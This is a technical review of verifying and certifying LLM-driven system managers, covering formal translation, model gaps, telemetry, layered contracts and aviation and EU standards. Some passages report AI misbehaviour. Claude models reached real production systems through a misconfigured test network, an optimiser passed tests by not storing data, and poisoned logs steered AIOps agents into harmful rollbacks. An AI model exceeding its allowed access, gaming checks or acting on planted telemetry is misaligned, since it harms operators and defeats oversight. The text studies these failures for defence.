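*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) guarantees that any plan it outputs for a robot or other machine meets the formal requirements, but explicitly does not guarantee that it will output a plan. An LLM translates the requirements from ordinary language into logic, and an expert reviews the formulas. The LLM then writes a complete plan. The solver Z3 checks physical conditions, such as whether a block is free to be picked up, and the tool Spot checks the order of events. If a check fails, the LLM receives a report of which step broke which rule and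 writes a new plan, up to 20 times in the main experiment.

In one example, a driver must visit cities C and D before G. The LLM's first route goes to C but reaches G without visiting D, so Spot rejects it. The LLM then receives feedback on which rule it violated, and its next route detours through D and passes the check.

SafePilot divides a task into smaller ones if the LLM's token probabilities suggest that it is too uncertain about the task. This helped in tests with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both now old models, on puzzles in which a robot arm rearranges blocks. Telling the LLM why its plan had failed also led to more valid plans than telling it only that the plan was invalid. Even with both aids, success fell as the number of blocks rose from 5 to 13. Allowing more attempts produced more valid plans.

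The main difference from the rule lists is that Xu and colleagues assume every action has one known result. Their verified plan for one block puzzle has 12 steps. If each step worked with probability 0.7, like the moves in the grid world, the arm would complete the plan as verified only about 1.4% of the time. At 99% per step, it would do so 89% of the time. If the arm drops a block, the proof no longer covers the rest of the plan. A rule list still gives an action for whatever state comes next, and PRISM's calculation already includes the chance of slips.

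A robot arm can often stop after an action fails and wait for a new plan, so a fixed plan with repeated checks may be good enough. A moving vehicle or a web service during a surge in traffic may not have time to wait, so its controller needs a verified response to failed actions before it starts.

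## What the proofs assume: requirements, system models and telemetry

A SafePilot plan is guaranteed to work only if every action has the one expected result, and all the other guarantees are also conditional. A verifier checks a controller against a formal requirement and a model of the managed system, but it cannot check whether the requirement or the model is right. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) define the requirement gap as the difference between the written requirement and what people want, and the model gap as the difference between the model and the real system. They argue that even a complete formal proof closes neither gap. A self-managing system also depends on telemetry, which consists of the logs, measurements and alerts its manager acts on.

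### From a policy to a formula

An engineer or an LLM translates a policy into temporal logic by choosing propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment, and then connecting them with operators such as G ("at every moment") and → ("if … then").

Take the policy "do not restart the database during peak hours", with peak hours from 18:00 to 22:00. Two reasonable translations are:

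G(peak → ¬restart_begins)

G(peak → ¬restarting)

Suppose the manager starts a restart at 17:58 and it takes five minutes. The first formula allows this because the restart began before the peak, but the second forbids it because the database is still restarting from 18:00 to 18:03, when customers are trying to order. A monitor can enforce the first formula by checking the time. To enforce the second, it also needs the maximum restart time. If that is five minutes, it must block restarts after 17:55.

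Both formulas also forbid a restart at 19:00 even if the database has stopped responding, although the operator probably meant to forbid only optional restarts. The operator may also have used "peak hours" to mean heavy traffic, in which case a Sunday morning sale should count.

A third translation, G(¬peak → restart_allowed), restricts nothing when peak is true, although it looks plausible. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so at 20:00, during peak hours, this formula holds whatever the manager does.

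### How often LLMs translate correctly

LLMs sometimes mistranslate requirements into formal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six LLMs translate 15 requirements from real specification documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. For a requirement that permitted manual override except under certain conditions, only 17% were correct, mainly because the models reversed the implication. Of the roughly 110 incorrect formulas, 32 left out part of the requirement and 23 could be true even when the requirement was violated.

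At a success rate of 83%, about 17 formulas would be wrong in a set of 98, the number that people checked for Soteria. At least one of five attempts was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements, depending on the model, but repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise the correct one. Agreement between attempts was a poor guide to correctness, partly because differently written formulas can have the same meaning. GPT-5.2 repeated the same formula least often but was right most often.

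A formula must also use propositions that the monitor can evaluate. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that older general-purpose models often used names that didn't match the context they were given, and that the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translated only 15.4% of requirements correctly. Suppose a formula refers to "peak_hours" but the monitor only defines "high_traffic". If the monitor treats unknown names as false, it will never enforce the rule. It should reject the formula instead.

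#### The figure of 24.8% to 34.2%

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. They cite *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were semantically correct. A PDDL problem file lists objects, an initial state and a goal, and a conventional planner then searches for a plan.

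The benchmark covers three toy domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A program compares each translation with a reference problem, accepting different object names and equivalent goals that are worded differently. A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's files and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for a different model, Gemma 2 27B, after fine-tuning. Many errors came from models adding object types that these versions of the domains do not use, rather than from misreading the text. Accuracy was much higher when the comparison ignored the added types.

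Newer models have nearly solved this benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on samples of 60 problems, with up to two rounds of repair. They also tested a version of PDDL that adds time and numerical quantities. The ranges in the table cover prompts with and without a worked example.

| Model and problems | Passed the automatic checks | Matched the reference |
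|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Planetarium, 2024 | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.5, Planetarium | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Planetarium | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, time and quantities | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, time and quantities | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The survey's range therefore no longer reflects what LLMs can do on these toy problems. The low figures in the last two rows are hard to interpret because the comparison there was stricter. Any difference in the objects, initial facts, goal or quantity to optimise counted as a mismatch, even if the file was an acceptable reading of the text.

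The automatic checks included an LLM that judged whether each file was faithful to the description. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs from runs with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, they agreed with this judge on only 13. Three of the 12 files it had accepted were unfaithful.

Planning benchmarks are also only indirect evidence about safety rules. A wrong goal usually produces a visibly useless plan, but a wrong prohibition may go unnoticed until it fails to block something it should have.

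#### Finding a mistranslation

Krentsel and colleagues point out that people can often judge a concrete case more easily than they can state a general rule. Engineers can therefore generate several translations and have a solver search for a log that satisfies one formula but not another. For the first two database formulas, the solver could find the restart at 17:58, and the operator would only have to decide whether that restart should be allowed. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend a tool that draws a formula as a timeline, which also helps people who do not read logic. Comparing formulas cannot reveal an omission they all share, such as the missing exception for a database that has stopped responding.

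### A correct proof about a different system

Suppose a database is either up or down. If it is up, it goes down in the next minute with probability a = 0.001. If it is down, it comes back in the next minute with probability b = 0.2, so an outage lasts five minutes on average. Let d be the share of time that it is down. In the long run, the database goes down as often as it comes back, so

(1 − d) × a = d × b, which gives d = a / (a + b)

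With these values, d is about 0.50%, and the database meets a requirement of at most 0.6% downtime. A year later, the database holds much more data and takes ten minutes to recover on average, so b is 0.1. Downtime is now 0.99%, and the database no longer meets the requirement. The original proof is still correct for the old value of b, but that value no longer describes this database.

A missing dependency can cause a larger error. Suppose the service has two copies of the database, each down 0.5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. But if both use the same storage system, and it is unavailable 0.1% of the time, both are down for at least 8.8 hours a year. Engineers can correct an outdated probability by measuring it again, but this model has no probability for the shared storage. A ProbGuard chain may similarly lack a predicate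 that matters.

A safeguard can also depend on an assumption that turns out to be false. Krentsel and colleagues describe Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models performed security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a partner's test environment was misconfigured. In three runs, the models used the internet to access the production systems of three organisations, which they treated as part of the exercise. A proof that every command passes through an enforcer would fail in the same way if the network had an unknown exit.

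#### Checking whether the model still fits

Ferrando (2025) notes in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that formal methods typically assume complete and accurate models, and that monitoring the running system can compensate when a model is incomplete or inaccurate. ENTRUST already does this for the parameters its sensors measure.

A monitor could count the database's recoveries. If b is still 0.2, 50 minutes of downtime should include about ten recoveries, and the chance of five or fewer is only 4.8%. An alarm at five or fewer would have about a 62% chance of detecting a fall in b to 0.1. However, even at the higher rate of downtime, 50 minutes would take about three and a half days to accumulate, and the manager would rely on the old value until then.

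Krentsel and colleagues recommend a monitor for every important assumption, with a response that engineers choose in advance, such as switching to a fallback. The alarm can then come before the requirement fails. But these monitors cover only assumptions that somebody has written down. A monitor of total downtime would also detect the effect of the shared storage, but only after both copies had gone down.

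#### What only operation reveals

Engineers who discover the shared storage can add it to the model. A proof based on the larger model still cannot show that nothing else is missing, because it covers only what the model contains. Engineers also cannot test every situation on the real service, because some are too rare, expensive or dangerous, and the service keeps changing. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally certify a model of an open, changing system as complete, and that some gaps will appear only in operation.

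They accept that closed problems are different. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, engineers can list every input and prove that every sum is right, although this proof would not cover overheating. Their argument also doesn't imply that any particular gap was impossible to find earlier. Simply trying to open an outside connection would probably have exposed the misconfigured test environment.

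If some gaps will appear only in operation, the operator should limit the damage they can do. Krentsel and colleagues suggest increasing a program's exposure in stages. A new manager could first respond to recorded alerts, then to live ones without its commands taking effect, and then manage a small share of the servers. When something goes wrong, engineers should find out whether the requirement, the model or the check was at fault, and correct it as well as the program.

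### Telemetry that is missing, wrong or hostile

False telemetry may lead a manager to take a permitted action for a false reason. Suppose an incorrect log entry leads the manager to attribute slow responses to release 58. The verified plan to roll back that release still passes every check, so the manager removes a release that was working properly.

Misleading telemetry is often unintentional. A sensor may be broken, or an alert out of date. Missing data is particularly misleading. If the log collector crashes, the manager receives no error messages, just as it might if the system were healthy. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that an agent reading conventional logs cannot distinguish the two cases.

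Attackers can also influence what a manager reads. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that clients choose some of the text that cloud services record, such as file names and request parameters, and argues that defenders should treat logs as untrusted input. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues describe their study, *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, as the first security analysis of LLM-based operations agents. Schneier's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) says that false data could trick such agents into harmful repairs, including replacing a program with an older, vulnerable version. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that manipulated agents compromised the clusters they managed.

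Koetzle and Pasquini warn in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* that standard defences against injected instructions do not stop manipulation through false telemetry. One likely reason is that false telemetry need not contain an instruction. It can suggest a wrong cause, and the LLM then chooses the harmful action itself when it tries to remove that cause.

#### Separating data from text

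A more specific defence uses the known structure of the telemetry to remove untrusted text. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, this blocked the attacks without reducing the agents' normal performance.

He and Yu propose replacing most log text with typed records. A record might state that the payment service changed from "ready" to "degraded", with one of three copies available. Error messages and other free text go into separate storage, and the record only refers to them. Each batch of records has a signature, sequence numbers and a link to the previous batch. Before an agent reads the records, a program checks whether any are missing or altered. If the sequence is complete, the agent can conclude that an event was not recorded, rather than having no information about it.

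In He and Yu's tests, the system detected all 500 attempts to tamper with stored records, and none of 50 injection attempts against each configuration succeeded. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8%, and a real attacker would adapt to the defence. The signatures show that an authorised program sent a record and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the record is true, so a broken sensor can produce validly signed false readings. The guarantee also doesn't cover false records signed by a compromised server, or events that no program was set up to record.

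*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests that operators look for other signs of manipulation by comparing the events that programs sent with those that arrived, and by checking whether a single source accounts for most of the failures.

The conditions that permit a dangerous action should depend on data that outsiders cannot write. For example, before undoing a release, the manager could send its own test requests to the old and new versions instead of relying on a log entry. The LLM can still read the logs to form a hypothesis. An attacker who writes false log entries may then be able to cause needless restarts but not a deletion.

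### When an LLM also writes the requirement or the model

Conventional verification, including ENTRUST's, depends on the same inputs. Krentsel and colleagues trace both gaps through decades of work in software engineering and AI. An operator who rejected LLM managers only because their guarantees are conditional would have to reject conventional managers too.

The dependence is harder to manage when an LLM also writes the inputs to the proof. An engineer who writes the database formula by hand has to choose a proposition, and may notice that "restart begins" and "restarting" differ. An LLM makes the choice in seconds and may not mention it. Ferrando therefore argues against accepting LLM-written properties at face value. Formal checks can find a contradiction between two formulas, or a formula that nothing can violate, but they cannot detect that a consistent formula has the wrong meaning.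 Dantas and colleagues warn that a model checker given such a formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan.

An LLM can also invent an assumption. If it writes into the system model that a restart never loses an order, every proof that uses that model depends on that assumption. Measured probabilities are safer than ones an LLM supplies, and engineers should record where each number came from.

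Mistakes are hardest to detect when the same LLM writes the requirement, the system model, the controller and the monitor, because all four may share an omission and still be consistent. Krentsel and colleagues warn that adding AI reviewers does not solve this if they work from the same documents. New evidence has to come from people who know what they want and from measurements of the running service.

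Automated search makes any gap in the requirements or the system model more likely to be exploited. In one of Krentsel and colleagues' examples, an optimiser tasked with speeding up a data store increased its throughput about sixfold by not storing the data. The test values were predictable, so the program generated them again on request and passed every correctness test. Nobody had specified that the program must keep the data its users gave it. An LLM that revises a controller until a model checker accepts it could exploit an omission in the same way. For example, if the model of the web service leaves out the requests that each restart drops, a controller that constantly restarts copies might pass.

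None of these translation studies measured how often human engineers make the same mistakes, so an LLM's first draft may be no worse than an engineer's. But engineers who write a rule can usually explain what they meant by it, whereas an LLM's explanation may repeat the mistake in its formula.

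## From separate guarantees to certification

Suppose an operator has a set of verified plans for undoing releases, a scaler with a proven switching condition, and a test in which the LLM made no mistakes. Each supports a different claim under different assumptions. Before letting the manager act without approval, the operator needs to know what the three guarantee together and whether that would satisfy whoever has to approve the system.

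### Three layers of contracts

Bensalem and colleagues propose a chain of assume–guarantee contracts. Such a contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Two components fit together if the guarantee of one supplies the assumption of the next. The proposal has three layers:

- The user layer checks a plan against the user's instructions, policy and ethical rules before anything happens.
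- The operational layer checks whether the current situation is within the operating conditions. It also decides which actions the agent may take and how long it may continue before the next checkpoint.
- The functional layer supervises the actions while they happen, and corrects or stops them.

In the paper's example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if residents need it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The table compares this example with one in which a manager plans to undo release 58 of the web service.

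| Layer | Robot | Web service |
|---|---|---|
| User | Rejects a plan that omits the water or enters a room during a rest period | Rejects a plan that undoes a release without testing whether it is reversible |
| Operational | Blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits speed in a dim corridor | Blocks the undo if telemetry is missing or an engineer has just installed release 59, and allows only adding copies |
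| Functional | Stops for a resident in the corridor and limits the force of the arm | Keeps enough copies running during the undo, and hands over to the scaler if spare capacity runs low |

Information also flows upwards. When rearranged furniture blocks the delivery in room 18, the functional layer reports it and the robot gets a new plan. A leftover lock file could similarly force a new plan in the web service. If the layers set different limits, the strictest applies. For example, if policy allows 20 copies but the cloud provider has room for only 12, the limit is 12.

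Writing down the contracts helps engineers find gaps between mechanisms that each work as intended. For example, a plan verifier guarantees only that the manager tests a release before undoing it, but the functional layer may assume the release is still reversible when the undo starts.

### Whether two layers could be enough

Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three separately certified layers are necessary, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. An agent can check a plan against policy before it observes anything, but it can check the situation only after reading its sensors, and the movement only while it is moving. Their proof also requires the policy check to come before any action, because physical actions are usually irreversible. They then consider the three ways of merging two layers and conclude that each merged design either fails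 one of these conditions or still contains the three stages implicitly.

Because the claim allows for hidden stages, a single program that performs all the checks in order counts as three layers, which makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Bensalem and colleagues do say they are not claiming that single-layer certification is logically impossible.

One step of the proof also fails for the web service. According to that step, if a merged layer checks policy only after observing the situation, an unauthorised plan may already have begun. But a manager can read telemetry without changing anything, so one program can check the policy and the current state together immediately before each command, while another supervises the execution. Some policies require this combined check. For example, whether a restart violates "no optional restarts during heavy traffic" depends on the traffic at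 that moment.

So the web service needs all three checks, but two layers would be enough. The better argument for separate layers is that if each one records its own verdicts, engineers can measure how often each is wrong and find out which one failed.

### Adding up the probabilities

Suppose engineers have shown that each of three properties holds on any day with probability at least 0.99: the manager follows policy, it acts only within the operating conditions, and the service has enough copies. Each property then fails with probability at most 0.01. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the three failure probabilities, which is at most 0.03, so all three hold with probability at least 0.97.

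This bound needs no assumption about how the failures are related. If each property holds with probability exactly 0.99 and they are independent, all three hold with probability 0.99³, or about 0.9703. If they always fail on the same days, that probability is 0.99, so dependence makes little difference here.

An exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(all three hold) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

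U, O and F are the events that the user, operational and functional layers deliver their guarantees. Engineers can estimate each factor in the product from the cases in which the earlier layers succeeded. In an illustration, Bensalem and colleagues give the three events probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Subtracting the sum of the failure probabilities from 1 gives a lower bound of 0.77 on the probability that all three layers deliver. If the later layers do better once the user layer has removed bad plans, so that their conditional probabilities are 0.94 and 0.96, the product is 0.857.

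Another of their formulas has an error that could matter in a certificate. It starts from the lower bound and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. They present the result as a lower bound too, but the formula counts the case where all three layers fail at once as safe. In their illustration, it gives 0.830, which is higher than the 0.826 they calculate exactly from the same inputs. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound, here 0.81. The illustration's inputs also contradict each other, so it contains two supposedly exact results, 0.826 and 0.857.

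Engineers must check that probabilities refer to the same unit, such as a day or an alert, before combining them. A combined figure of 0.97 per day permits a failure on about 11 days a year, whereas 0.97 per alert permits failures on up to 43 of the 1,440 alerts in a single day.

Statistical confidence also declines when engineers combine results. If each figure of 0.99 comes from a test with 95% confidence, there is up to a 15% chance that at least one of the three is too high. For 95% confidence in the combined figure, each test needs about 98.3% confidence, which raises the number of faultless trials per property from 299 to 408.

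### Checks that fail together

If three different properties must all hold, it helps when their failures coincide, because more days are then free of any failure. Coinciding failures are a problem for several checks against the same harm, since the harm occurs only if all of them miss it. A second check adds no protection if it misses every harmful undo that the first one misses.

Checks that use the same LLM tend to make the same mistakes, and checks that rely on the same data can too. Suppose a reversibility test installs releases in an environment with one server per service, and a different LLM then reviews the test's log. Both checks will miss a fault that appears only when old and new versions run side by side. If engineers tune two monitors on the same past alerts, and none of those alerts involved a database failure, both monitors may miss one.

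Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a model of the physical system that shares nothing with the LLM, or using different LLMs in different layers, though they note that different LLMs still share much of their training data. In the web service, the scaler could count incoming requests itself instead of relying on the logs that the LLM reads. Unless engineers have measured how often two checks fail together, they should assume that the better check catches everything the other one does. Under that assumption, the weaker check adds nothing to the guarantee, though it may still help in practice.

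### An assurance case for the web service

ENTRUST fills in an assurance case while the system runs. For the web service's manager, the top claim could be:

*The manager may add copies, restart copies or undo the latest release without asking a person. Under the stated operating conditions, it makes recent orders unreadable less than once in ten years on average.*

A complete case would set a limit for every serious harm, including outages. The operating conditions could be:

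- Traffic grows by at most one copy's worth per minute and never exceeds what 20 copies can handle.
- A new copy starts within a minute.
- Telemetry arrives complete.
- Every program that changes releases takes the same lock first.
- The LLM, prompt and tools are the versions that engineers tested.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The manager cannot delete data or leave the range of 4 to 20 copies | Restricted credentials and an enforcer, with a proof for any LLM output | No command bypasses them |
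| It undoes a release only after that release has passed a reversibility test | Verified plans that ordinary code enforces, and conditional commands | The formal requirement means what the operator intended |
| The test rarely passes an irreversible release | Trials with releases that engineers know to be irreversible | The trials resemble real releases |
| The service has enough copies for its traffic | Proof of the switching condition for the scaler | The limits on traffic and start-up time are right |
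| The LLM chooses a wrong but permitted action on at most 1 alert in 1,000 | 3,000 different test alerts without a mistake | Neither the model nor the kind of alert has changed |
| The scaler takes over when an operating condition fails | A monitor for each condition, which engineers test by breaking the condition on purpose | The list of conditions is complete |

The weakest part of the claim about orders is the reversibility test. Suppose the enforcer allows two undos a week, or about 100 a year, and 5% of releases are irreversible. The manager would then try to undo about five irreversible releases a year. To let through no more than one every ten years, the test can miss at most 2% of them. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 149 irreversible releases without a miss. A team that publishes ten releases a week produces only about 26 irreversible ones a year, so it would need almost six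 years. Engineers could create artificial ones, but these may be easier to detect.

A better LLM would help only by proposing fewer undos. An LLM manipulated through false log entries could do much worse. If the entries steer the manager towards undoing irreversible releases, it might try to undo all 26 in a year, and a test that misses 2% of them would let one through about every two years.

The operator can require a person to approve any release that changes how the service stores data, or add a check that uses different evidence, such as running the old and new versions side by side on copies of recent orders. Otherwise, the operator has to accept a weaker top claim.

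### What certification asks beyond proofs

In certification, an independent body examines the evidence and approves a system for a stated use. The body needs traceability, which means being able to follow the argument from each requirement to a design decision, a test and a result. Ferrando notes that standards for aircraft software (DO-178C) and road vehicles (ISO 26262) require both traceability and structured evidence of safety.

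*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) summarises how such standards grade software by risk. DO-178C has five levels, and the most critical requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers can do this for an enforcer that is only a few lines long. Such tests would establish almost nothing about an LLM, because its code does not contain the conditions on which it decides.

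Engineers can still trace requirements to tests of the LLM's behaviour, but good coverage is hard to achieve. Tuan and Sanyal had LLMs generate 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. Their best method, which used a structured description of the industry and its rules, covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common method based on invented users.

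#### Qualifying the tools

Certifiers also ask whether they can trust the tools that produced the evidence. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) gives a rule for AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Anyone who relies on the output without such a check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

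Suppose an LLM writes a rule list and the model checker PRISM verifies it. By EASA's logic, the LLM may need no qualification, but PRISM would, because nobody checks its answer. The enforcer, the plan verifier and the program that builds the system model from measurements would need it for the same reason. This favours designs in which a small conventional program decides whether to accept what an LLM proposes.

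#### Changes and responsibility

An approval applies to a particular configuration, which for an LLM manager includes the model, prompt, tools, formal requirements and enforcer. Change control means that nobody alters any of these without assessing which evidence the change invalidates. A component that edits the prompt during operation, like the Meta-Learner in POLARIS, conflicts with change control unless the approval covers every edit it could make. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that names one version of an agent and states what that version may do, under which rules and with how much autonomy.

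Somebody must also be accountable for the manager's mistakes. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent checked new customers against a sanctions list. It missed two matches because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Under the country's money-laundering law, the bank, not the supplier, is liable for such a miss. An operator who rents an LLM may likewise be responsible for a component that only the supplier can inspect.

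EASA tells authorities to ask applicants who remains responsible under advanced automation. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because the person's role must be realistic in both normal and abnormal operation. A role that requires approving 1,440 actions a day is unlikely to be realistic.

### Standards and law in December 2026

Aviation has the most developed plans for certifying AI, but its main documents are still drafts. EASA distinguishes four levels of AI. Level 0 covers automated analysis with no link to decisions. At Level 1, AI assists people, and at Level 2 it acts under their oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A manager that acts on alerts without approval would be at Level 3.

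In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover Level 1 and 2 systems trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. EASA plans to add generative AI, which includes LLMs, later. An autonomous LLM manager therefore falls outside the proposal because of both its autonomy and its use of generative AI. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that also covers Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). The consultation on it closed in August.

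The industry's own standard is also late. In August 2025, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish ED-324/ARP6983, their joint guidance on machine learning in aircraft systems, in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents due in mid-2027. For now, an applicant would probably do better to treat the LLM as untrusted and certify a conventional enforcer and fallback controller around it.

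Outside aviation, functional-safety standards cover software whose failure could injure people. Tuan and Sanyal mention ISO 26262 and, for medical devices, IEC 62304, but find no equivalent for AI agents in businesses. Nirujan and colleagues observe that several older standards assume deterministic behaviour. Ferrando argues that certification will have to accept evidence collected during operation as well as before it.

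The AI Act has taken effect in stages since August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards first.

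These duties will apply to only some self-managing software. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. In the Act's original text, this area covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A manager that protects a power grid's control system may therefore count as high-risk, but one that adds copies of a web shop is very unlikely to. The Omnibus also changed the Act's scope, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, so operators of borderline systems need to check the amended text.

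For most self-managing software, no authority has to approve the manager. The operator decides whether to use it, perhaps together with customers, auditors or insurers. An assurance case is still useful for that decision, but people outside the company might never examine it.

### Obstacles to approval

#### Runs that depend on one another

Standard tests assume independent trials, but alerts from the same incident share a cause. Suppose 3,000 test alerts come from 150 incidents of 20 alerts each, and the LLM either handles every alert in an incident correctly or mishandles them all. If it makes no errors in the test, engineers can conclude only that it mishandles at most about 2% of incidents. Treating the 3,000 alerts as independent would give a limit of 0.1%, which is 20 times too low.

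Bensalem and colleagues review several statistical methods that tolerate some dependence. One group works like a bet against the claim that the LLM fails on at least 1% of incidents. Engineers start with a stake of 1, increase it by about 0.505% after every success and halve it after every failure. If the failure probability is always at least 1%, regardless of earlier outcomes, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it reaches 20, engineers can reject the claim with 95% confidence.

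This takes 595 incidents without a failure, or 733 successes if there is one failure, compared with 299 incidents without a failure in the ordinary test. But engineers may check the result after every incident, and earlier incidents may influence later ones. The result shows only that the failure probability was below 1% for at least one incident, so it could have been low at first and be high now. According to Bensalem and colleagues, no current method handles dependent runs, several different layers and shared failures together.

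#### Suppliers that change the model

When a supplier replaces the LLM, the contracts between the layers stay the same, but engineers must re-estimate the probabilities. In the assurance case above, the new model invalidates the claim about wrong but permitted actions. The limits on copies, the order of calls and the proof about spare capacity remain valid because they hold for any LLM output. The operator can therefore restrict the new model to adding copies while engineers test it.

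Grading 3,000 alerts takes experts 250 hours, so repeating this for a new model every two months would take 1,500 hours a year, close to a full-time job. Engineers can save most of this time by reusing alerts with known answers, as long as nobody has tuned the new model on those alerts and the service has not changed much.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) cites final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on change control plans that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices set out in advance. An operator could similarly agree on the tests and pass mark for a new LLM before it arrives. Such a plan does not help if the supplier changes the model without notice. Researchers have also paid little attention to how long evidence stays valid. Of the 262 papers on validating AI agents that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 were mainly about behaviour and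 only 14 about validity over time.

Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong. The scaler already allows this. If traffic grows by 1.2 copies' worth per minute instead of the assumed 1.0, the service is short by at most 0.4 of a copy. Nobody knows how to measure the size of such an error for an LLM, where rewording a log line may leave the decision unchanged or reverse it.

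#### Several managers on one system

A proof about one manager may no longer hold when another manager shares the same resources. Suppose a web shop and a reporting service, each with its own manager, use one database that accepts 1,000 connections, and every copy of either service opens 30. Each manager may run up to 20 copies, which need 600 connections. Both managers can stay within their limits and still need 1,200 connections together, 200 more than the database accepts.

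Engineers can divide the resource by contract, for example by giving each service 500 connections, enough for 16 copies. The proof for each manager then relies on the other keeping to its share. This reasoning is valid for a safety property, even though it looks circular. If each manager keeps to its share as long as the other has done so up to that moment, neither can be the first to exceed it, so no violation ever occurs. The reasoning fails for requirements that something eventually happens. If each manager is only guaranteed to release a lock after the other has released one, both may wait forever.

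Managers that exchange messages can also mislead one another. The user layer checks whether a person authorised a request, but not whether a message from another agent is true or where its instructions came from. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person. Dantas and colleagues list verifying interacting agents as one of their ten open problems, because checking each agent separately cannot reveal failures that spread between them.

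#### Thin evidence

Dantas and colleagues also rated the evidence behind nine principal claims in the field. They used GRADE, a scheme from medicine with four levels of certainty, from High to Very Low. They rated seven claims Very Low, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one. Most of the seven rest on a single study in a narrow domain. The seven include ProbGuard's early warnings without false alarms, the verifier tax, and the finding that enforcing temporal rules during operation achieves 100% conformance.

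The two claims rated Moderate would not help an operator much. One is that none of 16 tested agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark. The other is that LLMs write temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time. The ratings are also fairly generous, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High, whereas observational studies start at Low under GRADE's guidelines.

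A certifier should apply these ratings only to properties the proofs do not cover, such as how often an agent completes its task or how early a monitor gives a warning. Agent-C's perfect conformance, for example, follows from a theorem about its formal rules, and repeating the experiment would not make the theorem more certain.

Dantas and colleagues recommend published code, fixed model versions, repeated runs with confidence intervals, and tests of the same tasks by several laboratories. However, replication takes time, and newer models may replace the tested ones before it is finished. Their own range for translation accuracy was out of date within months. Evidence from long-term use would be more valuable to a certifier, but it is scarce. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of mechanisms such as audit logs, drift monitors and automatic checks that block unsuitable updates. Many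 proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested it in realistic operation over a long period.
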